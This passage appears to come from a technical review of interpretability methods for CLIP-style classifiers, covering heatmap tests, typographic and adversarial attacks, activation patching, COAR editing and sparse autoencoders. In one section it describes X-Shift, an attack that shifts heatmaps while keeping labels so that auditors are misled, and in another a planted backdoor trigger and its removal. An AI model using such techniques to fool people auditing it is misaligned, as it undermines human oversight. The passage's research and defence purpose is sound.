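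Passing the parameter randomisation test is weak evidence that a heatmap is correct, because a method can depend on the parameters and still assign the wrong scores. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed full randomisation on a simple network with synthetic images, so the test could not rank them. CLIP's raw attention map should also pass, since random parameters would scramble the attention weights. But the map is identical for "goose" and "cat", so it cannot explain why the classifier chose one over the other. Checking whether the heatmap changes with the class name is therefore a useful extra test for vision-language classifiers, and it requires no retraining.

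### Objects with known positions

Many datasets include outlines of the objects in each picture, which makes it easy to measure whether a heatmap highlights the right one. Zhao and colleagues used 12,419 outlined ImageNet pictures for the pointing game, in which a heatmap scores a hit if its hottest point lies inside the outline. Grad-ECLIP scored a hit on 89.0% of pictures, and the next best method, CLIPSurgery, on 57.6%.

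Despite this lead, they describe localisation tests as "mainly a rationalization of the CLIP prediction, rather than a faithfulness metric". An outline records where the object is, but the network may have used something else. When CLIP labelled a park bench as a croquet ball, the heatmap highlighted the grass. If the grass did cause the error, the heatmap was correct but would score poorly against the outline of the bench.

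The same can happen with lettering. In one image that Baniecki and colleagues analysed with FIxLIP, the strongest interaction was between the caption word "doll" and an image patch that reads "dollar". A test that requires "doll" to match a doll would mark the explanation as wrong, even though it may accurately show a mistake by the model.

Baniecki and colleagues also devised a harder pointing game, in which each picture combines four ImageNet photographs, for example of a goldfish, a husky, a pizza and a tractor. The prompt first names one of the objects, then two, three and all four. They combined ten classes into ten such games of 50 pictures each, which gave 500 pictures for each number of named objects.

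FIxLIP scores every pair of a patch and a word, so the game can test whether it connects "husky" to the husky and not to the pizza. A positive score is correct if the patch belongs to the photograph of the named object, and a negative score is correct if it does not. If **e** with index "in" collects the scores for patches that match name k, and "out" the scores for patches that do not, the result is

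$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\sum_k \big(\|\mathbf{e}_{\mathrm{in},k,>0}\|_1 + \|\mathbf{e}_{\mathrm{out},k,<0}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \big(\|\mathbf{e}_{\mathrm{in},k}\|_1 + \|\mathbf{e}_{\mathrm{out},k}\|_1\big)}$$

where the double bars mean the sum of absolute values. Suppose the scores for "husky" add up to 6 on the husky, 1 on the goldfish, −2 on the pizza and −1 on the tractor. The 1 on the goldfish is the only mistake, so 9 of the 10 units are correct and the result is 0.9. The averages for CLIP ViT-B/32 include these:

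| Method | 1 name | 2 names | 3 names | 4 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME (attention and gradients) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (patch and word pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP (p = 0.7) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that ordinary heatmaps fail this check. Much of the failure occurs because an ordinary heatmap gives each patch only one score, which applies to every word in the prompt. If all scores are positive and all words count equally, heat on the husky is right for "husky" and wrong for the other names, so with n names the result cannot exceed 1/n. Grad-ECLIP's results with two, three and four names are close to these limits of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. A zero-shot classifier compares the picture with one class name at a time, and an experimenter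 can make a separate heatmap for each. The column for one name is the relevant one for that use, and it shows a much smaller gap between Grad-ECLIP and FIxLIP.

The chance level also depends on whether a map contains negative values. Baniecki and colleagues put it at 0.25, which is correct for random maps without negative values. Under the formula, random scores that are equally often positive and negative would average 0.5, because half would have the correct sign. FIxLIP scores well above both levels, but its advantage over Grad-ECLIP is smaller than it looks.

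The correct answers are also assumed, which is why Baniecki and colleagues call them "pseudo ground-truth". If the pizza contributes to CLIP's score for "husky", even a perfect explanation will score lower. With one object named and the same patch size, the same method, FIxLIP, scored 0.83 on CLIP and 0.90 on SigLIP-2. The difference could mean that SigLIP-2 is easier to explain, or only that it separates the objects better.

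*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) reused the game with a partly different set of ten classes, including koala, jeep and acorn. It turned ordinary heatmap methods into pairwise ones by hiding words in the prompt, recomputing the heatmap each time, and calculating each word's Shapley value for the heat on each patch. On CLIP ViT-B/16 with four names, Grad-ECLIP, an attention-based method and a similarity map called MaskCLIP each scored 0.25. Their pairwise versions scored 0.84, 0.90 and 0.89, and FIxLIP scored 0.79.

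MaskCLIP improved from 0.30 to 0.86 even with one name. With a single word, the Shapley value is the heatmap with the word minus the heatmap without it. The subtraction removes whatever the map highlights regardless of the class, which was probably most of MaskCLIP's heat. A difference between two class names would remove this shared part in a similar way.

Human judgement can also test whether heatmaps help people predict a model's output. Zhao and colleagues showed 34 people images with two captions each and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. The participants were right 67.6% of the time without heatmaps and 80.0% with Grad-ECLIP's. But each person judged only five images per condition. They always did the ones without heatmaps first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

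### Deletion and insertion

If a heatmap is faithful, removing the pixels it marks brightest should quickly damage the prediction. The deletion test removes pixels brightest first and records accuracy after each step. The insertion test starts with all of them removed and restores them in the same order. Neither test needs an outline or other ground truth, because both measure the network's own response.

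Zhao and colleagues changed 0.5% of the pixels at a time, for 100 steps, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They averaged the accuracy over the N steps and subtracted:

$$\mathrm{IMD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathrm{Acc}^{(n)}_{\mathrm{ins}} - \mathrm{Acc}^{(n)}_{\mathrm{del}}\right)$$

A good heatmap has a low deletion average and a high insertion average, and therefore a high IMD (insertion minus deletion). The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16 with heatmaps for the correct class. The last column shows how well the heatmap, treated as an outline of the object, overlaps with the real outline.

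| Method | Deletion | Insertion | IMD | Outline overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.287 |
| Grad-ECLIP without attention weights | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.331 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.347 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.248 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 0.125 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 0.001 |

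CLIPSurgery has the best overlap but only half of Grad-ECLIP's IMD. It gives nearly the same high value to the whole object. This fills the outline well but doesn't identify the most important pixels, so the first deletions have little effect. Removing the attention weights from Grad-ECLIP likewise improved the overlap and lowered the IMD. Tuning a method to match outlines could therefore make it less faithful.

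The pointing game and the removal tests also give conflicting results. XCLIP had the highest pointing game score with four names, but Baniecki and colleagues found that it failed to rank tokens correctly in their deletion and insertion test. They attribute this to the fact that XCLIP scores only pairs of a patch and a word, which leaves out what each token contributes alone.

The main objection to deletion is that it produces unnatural pictures, so accuracy may fall because the picture is damaged, not because the evidence the network used is gone. The deleted area can also carry information, since a blank area shaped like a goose still shows the goose's outline. For FIxLIP, raising p to 0.7, which favours lightly masked pictures during fitting, improved the results while less than half of the input was missing, and lowering it to 0.3 improved them after that.

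IMD values also need a baseline. Zhao and colleagues stopped when half of the pixels had changed, so they averaged deletion scores over pictures that were at least half complete and insertion scores over pictures that were at most half complete. A random pixel order would therefore probably give a negative IMD, so Grad-CAM's −0.074 does not show that it is worse than chance. In the version by Baniecki and colleagues, the curves run from the complete input to nothing, and a random order scores 0. Rankings also vary by task. CLIPSurgery's IMD ranked second among the published methods for classification but fifth of eight when CLIP had to find the right picture for a caption.

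Baniecki and colleagues also used a broader test that does not depend on one order of removal. They hid random sets of tokens 1,000 times and compared the similarity predicted from the explanation with CLIP's actual output. Grad-ECLIP and the other earlier methods reached a rank correlation of about 0.5. FIxLIP did better, partly because it fits its coefficients to predict the results of random masking. The test used the 1,000 image and caption pairs to which CLIP gave the highest similarity, so it provides little evidence about pictures that the model gets wrong.

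Zhao and colleagues' deletion test measures accuracy, which is unsuitable for explaining errors. Suppose the model answers "goose" for an image of a cat beside the written word "goose", and a faithful heatmap for "goose" highlights the word. Deleting the word corrects the answer, so accuracy rises and the heatmap scores worse on the test. With a heatmap for "cat", the answer is already wrong, so deletion cannot lower accuracy further. Tracking the goose score minus the cat score avoids both problems, because deleting the word lowers the difference and deleting the cat raises it.

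### Planted causes

When the experimenter has planted the cause, removing it leaves an ordinary picture instead of an artificial hole. The cause can be a written word, a visual artefact such as a watermark, or a backdoor trigger, which is a small pattern tied to a particular label by tampering with the training data. The experimenter knows which pixels contain the cause and can compare them with the heatmap.

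The strictest version also controls the training. The experimenter assigns labels at random and stamps each training picture with a mark that matches its label, so only the mark can help the network predict the labels of new pictures. If the network predicts those labels well, it must be using the mark, and a heatmap that highlights anything else is wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested attribution methods with altered datasets in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, an earlier study of classifiers other than CLIP. However, the result applies to a network trained for the test, and a method that succeeds there may still fail on the original CLIP, where many kinds of evidence overlap.

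With an unmodified CLIP, the experimenter can add text to the picture but has no such guarantee that the network uses it. A mask around the text shows where the word is, and it shows the cause of the error only if removing the word restores the right answer. There are four possible outcomes for a pair of pictures:

| Without the word | With the word | What the pair establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The word caused the error |
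| Wrong | Wrong | The word was not needed for the error |
| Right | Right | The word did not change the answer |
| Wrong | Right | The word helped |

Only pairs in the first row provide a true mask for an error. In the second row, the word may have changed one wrong answer to another, so the experimenter has to compare the answers as well.

This selection matters more with long class lists. In SCAM's test with two options, OpenAI's ViT-L-14 was wrong on fewer than 1% of pictures without text, so the writing must have caused nearly all of its errors on the handwritten versions. In Azuma and Matsui's tests on ten datasets, ViT-B/32 was wrong on 38.45% of pictures before they added text and 65.41% after. The text must have caused at least the increase of about 27 points, but the model could have made the other errors, more than half of the total, without it. Scoring heatmaps against the text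 in those pictures would be misleading.

The experimenter should also remove the writing but keep the note, as in NoSCAM, so that the two images differ only in the writing. If the heatmap is just as bright over the blank note, it is highlighting the note itself.

Even a mask that correctly marks the text is incomplete, because it doesn't cover the object. In the cat example, a faithful heatmap of the gap has a strong negative value on the cat. A test that required all the heat to be inside the text box would penalise this correct information. A fairer test would require a large positive value on the word and evaluate the rest of the map separately.

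A method that highlights text in every picture would also do well on successful attacks. The experimenter can detect such a method by including pictures from the third row, where the word failed to change the answer. The word may still have narrowed the gap in those pictures, so it is best to compare the heat on the text with the measured change in the gap. Across many pairs, the heat should be greatest where removing the text changes the gap most.

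### Adversarial noise

An adversarial perturbation under an l-infinity bound covers nearly every pixel, so it offers no comparable mask. The clean and the perturbed picture form a perfect pair, and replacing one with the other shows that the perturbation caused the error, but not which part of it did. Marking the pixels that changed most doesn't help much, because many of them change by the full amount ε. The effect of a change also depends on how sensitive the network is at that point. To a first approximation, the change in the gap is

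$$\Delta \approx \sum_{P}\ \sum_{i \in P} g_i\,\delta_i$$

where P runs over the patches, δᵢ is the change to colour value i, and gᵢ is the derivative of the gap with respect to that value. The inner sum estimates how much the perturbation of one patch contributed.

The experimenter can measure how much the changes in a region contribute to the error by restoring its patches to their clean values. Suppose the gap is −6 in the clean picture and 3 in the perturbed one. Restoring only the patches that cover the cat brings it to −4, while restoring only the background brings it to 2, so most of the harm came from the changes on the cat. Unlike deleting patches, restoring them doesn't create holes. Every colour value comes from either the clean or the perturbed picture, so the mixture stays within the same perturbation bound and looks like an ordinary photograph. Shapley values can account for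 patches that work together, with the clean picture instead of a blank one as the baseline.

These scores can differ from a heatmap of the perturbed picture. The heatmap shows the evidence for the wrong class, including evidence already in the clean picture, while restoration shows which changes caused the wrong answer. Sparse attacks such as XSPA, which alters an X-shaped set of pixels, do have a mask, but it also shows the changes rather than the evidence. The altered pixels can affect how the network processes the patches around them, so a heatmap that is bright outside the X can still be correct.

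### Attacks on the heatmap

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* describes X-Shift, an attack that tries to change the heatmap while keeping the label, whereas adversarial noise is usually meant to change the label. The attacker can run the model and compute gradients with respect to the image, but cannot alter the parameters or the training data. This level of access is realistic for CLIP, because anyone can download it.

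The attacker chooses a text such as "ground" and adjusts the picture to make some patches more similar to it and the others less similar. The optimisation also rewards keeping the original label, and the attack limits how many pixels may change. In one picture, the prediction remained "bench" while the highlight moved to a wall. Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, the image embeddings stayed fairly close to the originals, with cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.98. On ImageNet, about 60 to 70% of the most highlighted patches stayed the same, going by the reported overlaps. The shift was modest on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, where more than 80% stayed the same.

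The evidence that predictions stay right is weaker than the title suggests. The paper doesn't report how often labels changed on any of the datasets. It reports that no class probability changed by more than 0.004, but a change that small doesn't guarantee the same label. In the paper's own comparison, ordinary attacks changed the label while altering probabilities by as little as 0.0014. The comparison also records that X-Shift preserved the label, but for only one pair of classes on each of two models.

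The results of an ablation of the attack are also hard to reconcile with the text's explanation of them. According to the text, the heatmap barely moves without the term designed to shift it, but the accompanying figures show the lowest overlap, and so the largest movement, for that version.

It also matters which map the attack targets. X-Shift optimises against the similarity map, which is computed from the final patch tokens. CLIP discards those tokens when it makes a prediction, so an attacker can in principle change the map without changing anything the prediction uses. The maps from RISE and two other methods also changed under the attack, but the paper describes them as diffuse even on clean images. It doesn't test Grad-ECLIP, which starts from the class token.

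Still, the examples show that a classifier can give the right answer while its heatmap is misleading. The paper also describes earlier attacks on image classifiers other than CLIP. Some changed the image, and others trained the network to produce misleading heatmaps. Anyone who audits a classifier by looking at heatmaps can be deceived if someone else can influence the images or supply the model.

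However, a heatmap whose highlight moves may still be correct, because the network might reach the same label from different evidence in the perturbed picture. X-Shift's measurements compare heatmaps with heatmaps and predictions with predictions, so they cannot show whether this happened. Covering regions of the attacked picture could test this. If covering the wall leaves the answer at "bench" and covering the bench changes it, the heatmap is misleading. If covering the wall changes the answer, the perturbation has altered what the classifier relies on, and the heatmap is correct.

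## How can a prediction be divided among the model's internal parts?

Covering part of a photograph shows whether the prediction depends on that part, but not which attention heads and MLP blocks used it. To score these components, researchers can split up the residual stream, which is a sum with a separate term for each component. They can also switch components off, one at a time or many at once, and measure how the output changes. The two approaches may score the same head differently, because a head affects the answer both through its own term and through every later layer that uses its output.

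### Direct decomposition

At the end of the network, CLIP normalises the class token and applies a linear map to get the image embedding. The normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Both numbers depend on all the components together, so the embedding does not immediately split into separate parts. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, got round this by recording the two numbers for each picture and then treating them as constants. The normalisation becomes a fixed scaling plus a fixed offset, and they divide the offset equally among the attention terms. If P stands for the scaling and the linear map together, the embedding is, apart from that offset,

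$$\mathbf{x} = P\mathbf{z}_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H}P\mathbf{a}_{l,h} + P\mathbf{m}_l\right)$$

Each term is a vector in the space that images and texts share. To find how much a head contributed to the answer "goose" instead of "cat", an experimenter can therefore compare its term with the two class names:

$$d_{l,h} = \frac{(\mathbf{w}_{\text{goose}}-\mathbf{w}_{\text{cat}})\cdot P\mathbf{a}_{l,h}}{\tau\,\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

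where the class embeddings **w** have length 1 and τ is the temperature. The values for all the terms add up to the gap between the two scores. If the gap is 3 and one head has a value of 2, everything else in the network contributed 1.

A head's term is a sum over its input tokens, so it splits further into one value per patch. Adding these values over all patches gives a score for the head, and adding them over all heads gives a heatmap. The values keep their signs, so subtracting the heatmap for "cat" from the heatmap for "goose" preserves the evidence against an answer, which Grad-ECLIP loses. The values can also show which parts of the image a head draws on. For example, a head in layer 22 of ViT-L/14 contributed to the description "Photo taken in Paris, France", and most of that contribution came from the patches that show the Eiffel Tower. The same calculation could show which heads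 drew on the patches of a sticky note. However, a patch token in layer 22 may already contain information from elsewhere in the image, so the patch a head draws on is not always where the information originated.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing some with their averages over the ImageNet validation images, using three versions of CLIP trained on LAION-2B. Replacing the terms of all MLP blocks lowered zero-shot accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% for ViT-L/14 and from 70.22% to 67.04% for ViT-B/16. Replacing the terms of all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. In ViT-L/14, the terms of the 64 heads in those four layers therefore carry most of the information that separates one class from another.

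These experiments changed only the final sum. The late heads still took as input patch tokens that earlier heads and MLP blocks had transformed, so a component whose own term is negligible may still be essential. The decomposition leaves out these indirect effects, including the second-order effects that MLP neurons have through later heads.

### Heads described in words

The shared space also makes it possible to describe a head's term in words. TextSpan, which Gandelsman and colleagues designed for this purpose, collects the terms that one head produces for many pictures and looks for descriptions that capture how they vary. For a set T of descriptions and K pictures, the captured variance is

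$$V(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\mathrm{Proj}_T(\mathbf{c}_k-\bar{\mathbf{c}})\big\|^2$$

where **c**ₖ is the head's term for picture k, **c̄** is the average term, and Proj with index T keeps only the part that a combination of the descriptions' embeddings can reproduce. TextSpan picks the description whose direction captures the most variance, removes that direction from the terms and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats the process. The descriptions come from a pool of 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT.

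Some heads of ViT-L/14 have a clear theme. The top five descriptions for head 8 in layer 22 all name a letter, such as "A photo with the letter V". Other heads respond to colours, textures or the number of objects. With 60 descriptions per head and averages in place of all other terms, the model still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, so the descriptions preserve most of the information the classifier needs for ordinary pictures.

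A head's description can come only from the pool of candidate sentences, and Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT to add sentences about themes they had already noticed, including letters. Many heads also have descriptions that don't share a theme. The top five for one head in layer 20 include "an image of samoa", "Urban nostalgia" and "A photo with the letter K". The label "letters" therefore summarises how a head's output varies across ImageNet, but it does not establish that the head belongs to a typographic circuit, a set of heads that carries information about written words into the class token.

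Gandelsman and colleagues tested one group of labels by intervention. They took the heads that TextSpan associates with locations, replaced their terms with averages, and classified the birds in Waterbirds, where the background is misleading. For ViT-L/14, accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Part of this gain does not depend on the labels, because doing the same to ten random heads also raised accuracy, to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. For ViT-H/14, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%, although random heads didn't help at all.

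### Leave-one-out ablation and activation patching

Leave-one-out ablation switches off one component inside the running network. If f is the output of interest, the score of component j is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_j = f(\text{intact}) - f(\text{without } j)$$

Every later layer recomputes its contribution from the altered residual stream, so the score includes indirect effects that direct decomposition misses.

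Activation patching is a more controlled version that replaces a component's output with its output for a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for language models, and the picture pairs in SCAM suit it. For the photograph of a clock beside a note that reads "taxi" and its partner with a blank note, the experimenter first runs the model on the blank-note picture and saves every head's output. The experimenter then runs the model on the "taxi" picture, overwrites one head's output with the saved one, and records how far the "taxi" score falls relative to the "clock" score. Testing each of the 384 heads in ViT-L/14 separately takes 384 patched runs per pair.

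Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts reveals the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not the parts that detect a political leader or predict that the answer is a country. Similarly, patching between a "taxi" note and a blank note should reveal all heads that respond to the lettering. Patching between a "taxi" note and a "goose" note should reveal the heads that carry the particular word, but miss heads that only detect the presence of text.

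Patching outputs from the blank-note picture into the run on the "taxi" picture shows which heads the error depends on. The experimenter can also patch in the opposite direction to find which heads can produce the error by themselves. The results differ if several heads do the same job.

### Two redundant heads

Suppose heads A and B both carry a written word into the class token, and either head alone is enough to mislead the classifier. The output is now the correct-class margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong-class score, so a negative margin means an error. The margins in this table are made up, and the last column relates to a regression explained below.

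| Head A | Head B | Margin | Prediction of the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | −2 | −3.25 |
| Off | On | −2 | −0.75 |
| On | Off | −2 | −0.75 |
| Off | Off | 3 | 1.75 |

Switching off either head alone leaves the margin at −2, so leave-one-out gives each head a score of 0. But the answer becomes correct when both are off, so the two heads together cause the error, and testing heads only one at a time would miss this.

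A linear regression over all four cases does find them. It fits the formula

$$f \approx b + w_A s_A + w_B s_B$$

where s is 1 for a head that is on and 0 for a head that is off. The average margin is −2 when A is on and 0.5 when A is off, so A has a coefficient of −2.5. B has the same coefficient, and the intercept b is 1.75. The coefficients equal the Shapley values of the two heads.

But the regression is wrong about each individual case. For the intact model, it predicts a margin of 1.75 − 2.5 − 2.5 = −3.25, but the true margin is −2. It also predicts that switching off one head improves the margin by 2.5, but the margin doesn't change. A sum of separate contributions can't represent the rule that either head alone is enough to cause the error. The coefficients correctly show that both heads push towards the error, but they don't measure the effect of removing one head from the intact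 model.

Patching in the opposite direction would also have found both heads. If "off" means that a head has its output from the blank-note picture, the margin is 3 with both heads off, and inserting either head's output from the picture with the word lowers it to −2. But this direction would miss both heads if the error needed both, because inserting only one would do nothing. In that case, restoring either head in the run with the word would correct the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to the OR gates and AND gates of electronic circuits, and point out that each direction of patching reveals all the parts of only one kind of gate.

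Ablation can also cause redundancy. Some language models contain backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite *The Hydra Effect* (2023) as finding that the backup makes up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablating a head that normally adds 10 to the score would then lower the score by only 3, which is usually still enough to notice.

### Attribution patching

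Running the model once for every component is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect of a patch with a gradient. If **a**ⱼ is the output of component j and **ã**ⱼ is its replacement, attribution patching uses

$$f(\text{patched}) - f(\text{intact}) \approx (\tilde{\mathbf{a}}_j - \mathbf{a}_j)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{a}_j}$$

One backward pass supplies the derivatives for every component. As with Grad-ECLIP, these derivatives describe very small changes, so the estimate may be poor if the replacement is far from the original output. The estimate doesn't solve the problem of redundancy either. If the margin stays flat while the experimenter gradually turns down one of two redundant heads, the derivative for that head is zero.

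Integrated Gradients reduces the error from large changes. It averages the derivatives at several points between the original value and the replacement, so ten points take about ten times as much computation as one.

### COAR

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, scaled up the regression from the example to whole networks. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), switches off a random subset of components, records the margin for a picture, and repeats this many thousands of times. If Cₖ is the subset switched off in run k, COAR then chooses the intercept and one coefficient per component to minimise

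$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(b + \sum_{j\notin C_k} w_j - f(C_k)\Big)^2$$

Each picture has its own coefficients. They are useful if they predict the outcome of ablations that were not part of the fit, so Shah and colleagues drew new random subsets and calculated the correlation between the predicted and the measured margins. They did this for three networks:

| Network | Trained on | Components | Switched off per run | Runs for the fit |
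|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

On ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best of four alternatives. The others were a gradient estimate of leave-one-out and two methods derived from Integrated Gradients. COAR also had the highest average correlation on the other two networks. On ResNet-18, its correlation was 0.74 and fell only to 0.68 when the test switched off 15% of the filters instead of the 10% used for the fit.

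None of the three networks is a vision-language classifier. The comparison also favours COAR, because the test ablations resemble those used to fit it, whereas leave-one-out must estimate the effect of removing 1,136 filters together from the effects of removing each one separately. A correlation of 0.65 means the linear formula accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the margin. Predictions can also correlate strongly with the true margins and still be wrong. In the example with two heads, the correlation is 0.82, but every prediction is off by 1.25.

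The share of components switched off also affects the scores. If each head in the example is off with probability q, independently of the other, its coefficient is −5q. That is −2.5 when q is 50%, as in the table, but only −0.25 when q is 5%, because both heads are rarely off at the same time. At 5%, the predicted margin for the intact model is −2.01, which is almost exactly right, but the redundant heads again get scores close to zero. Switching off a larger share makes redundancy easier to see, but the scores then describe a more heavily damaged network.

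### Editing CLIP with COAR

Shah and colleagues also used the coefficients to decide which components to switch off permanently. Their editing method compares a component's coefficients on target pictures T, such as pictures under attack, with those on reference pictures R, such as the same pictures without the attack:

$$t_j = \frac{\mu_j(T)-\mu_j(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_j^2(R)/|R|}}$$

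Here μ is the average coefficient and σ² its variance. A component with a very negative value lowers the margin much more on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones. The method switches off the components with the most negative values.

They applied it to typographic attacks on a zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16. Accuracy was 95% on clean pictures of household objects, 51% with words typed into the pictures, and 54% with words physically present in the scene. Fifteen pairs of pictures with and without typed words were enough to choose 300 of the model's 82,944 components. Switching these off raised accuracy on held-out pictures to 89% for typed words and 86% for words in the scene, without affecting accuracy on the clean pictures.

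The improvement on real words is the most convincing result, because the method had used only typed ones. But the dataset has only 180 images, with and without eight attack words such as "taxi" and "twitter". If it includes each object once without text and once with every word, there are only 20 objects. Even if all 180 images were unrelated, an accuracy of 86% would be uncertain by about 5 points either way. A rise of 32 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a test with eight words can't show that the edit would work on the 206 words in SCAM. Each of the 300 components is also a single row of a weight matrix, so the edit doesn't show which heads process the word or what each row does.

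An edit can correct an error without revealing its cause. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues changed a ResNet-50's answer for one picture from "keyboard" to the correct label, "ballpoint pen", by switching off three filters. They could correct every misclassified picture in the ImageNet validation set, each with its own edit, and these edits lowered overall accuracy by a median of 0.2%. If a small edit can fix any error, finding one reveals little about why the error occurred. An edit that also works on held-out pictures is stronger evidence, because the same components then have to matter for many errors.

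They also tested the method on a failure whose cause they had planted. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a blue square in half of the aeroplane pictures, so that the square acted as a backdoor trigger. Adding the square to test pictures cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. They then used the method to select 25 filters from ten pairs of pictures with and without the square. Switching those filters off raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84%, and changed accuracy on pictures without it by no more than one point. The correlation between the outputs for the two versions of each picture rose from 0.41 to 0.92, so the edited network largely ignored the square.

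### Latents of a sparse autoencoder

A head or a row of weights may respond to several unrelated things, which makes its score hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's activations in terms of a larger set of learned units, called latents, that are often easier to name. For the final class token **z**, it gives

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_i a_i\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

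where **v**ᵢ is the fixed direction of latent i, aᵢ is its activation for this picture, **b** is a constant vector, and **ε** is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained autoencoders with 30,000 latents on several versions of CLIP. They allowed at most 64 latents to be active for any one picture, so each explanation involves a manageable number of them.

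To score a latent, they ask how the similarity y between the picture and a class name would change if its activation were zero. Attribution patching with a replacement value of zero gives the estimate

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

known as activation times gradient. A simpler technique, the logit lens, passes the direction **v**ⱼ on its own through the final normalisation and linear map. The result **u**ⱼ is a vector in the shared space, and its cosine similarity with the class name is the latent's score. The logit lens gives a latent the same score for every picture, even one in which the latent is inactive.

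Dreyer and colleagues worked out how the two scores are related. If the learned offset in the normalisation is small,

$$R_j \approx s_j\Big(\mathrm{LogitLens}_j - y\,\cos(\mathbf{u}_j,\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

The factor sⱼ measures how strong the latent is in this picture relative to the whole class token. The subtracted term accounts for the fact that cosine similarity depends only on the embedding's direction. A latent that points the same way as the embedding lengthens it without turning it towards the class name. If the picture has a similarity of 0.25 with "goose", and a latent has a logit lens score of 0.20 and a cosine of 0.9 with the embedding, the bracket is 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.025. Under the logit lens, this latent counts as evidence for "goose", but slightly increasing its activation would lower the similarity.

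Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods with deletion and insertion tests like those for heatmaps. In the deletion test, where a lower score is better, they set the ten highest-ranked latents to zero one after another and measured the area under the similarity curve, in per cent. On CLIP ViT-L/14, with 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes, activation times gradient scored about 17, the logit lens 20, and a random order between 25 and 26. In the insertion test, where a higher score is better, a random order scored about 10 and Integrated Gradients about 23. They report that activation times gradient recovered the similarity fastest.

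Multiplying the logit lens score by the activation made it about as good as the gradient methods for deletion, but it often did worse for insertion, where few latents are active and the correction matters more. The plain logit lens outperformed the other methods when the researchers ranked latents by their average scores on random pictures instead of pictures of the relevant class, because its scores don't depend on which pictures are used.

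These tests concern latents at the end of the network, followed only by the normalisation and a linear map. A gradient estimate is easier to get right there than in an early layer, where changing a latent could affect many later layers. The latents also describe what the embedding contains, but not which attention heads contributed it.

To find errors, Dreyer and colleagues first measured each latent's average contribution to a class on pictures of that class. They then examined pictures of other things that scored highly for the class, and flagged latents whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above that average. Inspecting the results for ViT-B/16 by hand, they counted 76 cases of words with several meanings (such as "crane"), 78 of compound nouns, 57 of misleading visual associations and 21 of text in the picture. The text was already in the ImageNet photographs, so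 it can cause errors without an attacker. A separate search in ViT-L/14 found latents for captions, watermarks, and the letter O or the digit 0.

In the 21 cases of text, longer prompts helped the model tell true members of a class from the misleading pictures. Templates such as "an image of a …" together with fuller class descriptions raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.117 (standard error 0.033). This area is the probability that a true member scores higher than a misleading picture. Templates alone raised it by 0.063, with the same standard error, which is too uncertain to rely on. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a short word in the picture matches a long prompt less well than a short one. They flagged these cases from scores and inspection, without matched pictures that lack the text, so the evidence that the text caused each error is weaker than in SCAM.

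Researchers can test such a score by changing the picture. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images, to tell melanoma from other skin lesions. A latent for a red hue contributed to the answer "not melanoma". When they made the pictures redder, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on the other lesions. This shows that the classifier relied on redness, consistent with the latent's score.

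### Zero, mean and resampled replacement

All the ablation methods have to replace the component's output with some value, because the later layers still take the residual stream as input and the replacement affects what they compute. Shah and colleagues therefore describe their scores as predictions of how the output changes under one particular kind of intervention.

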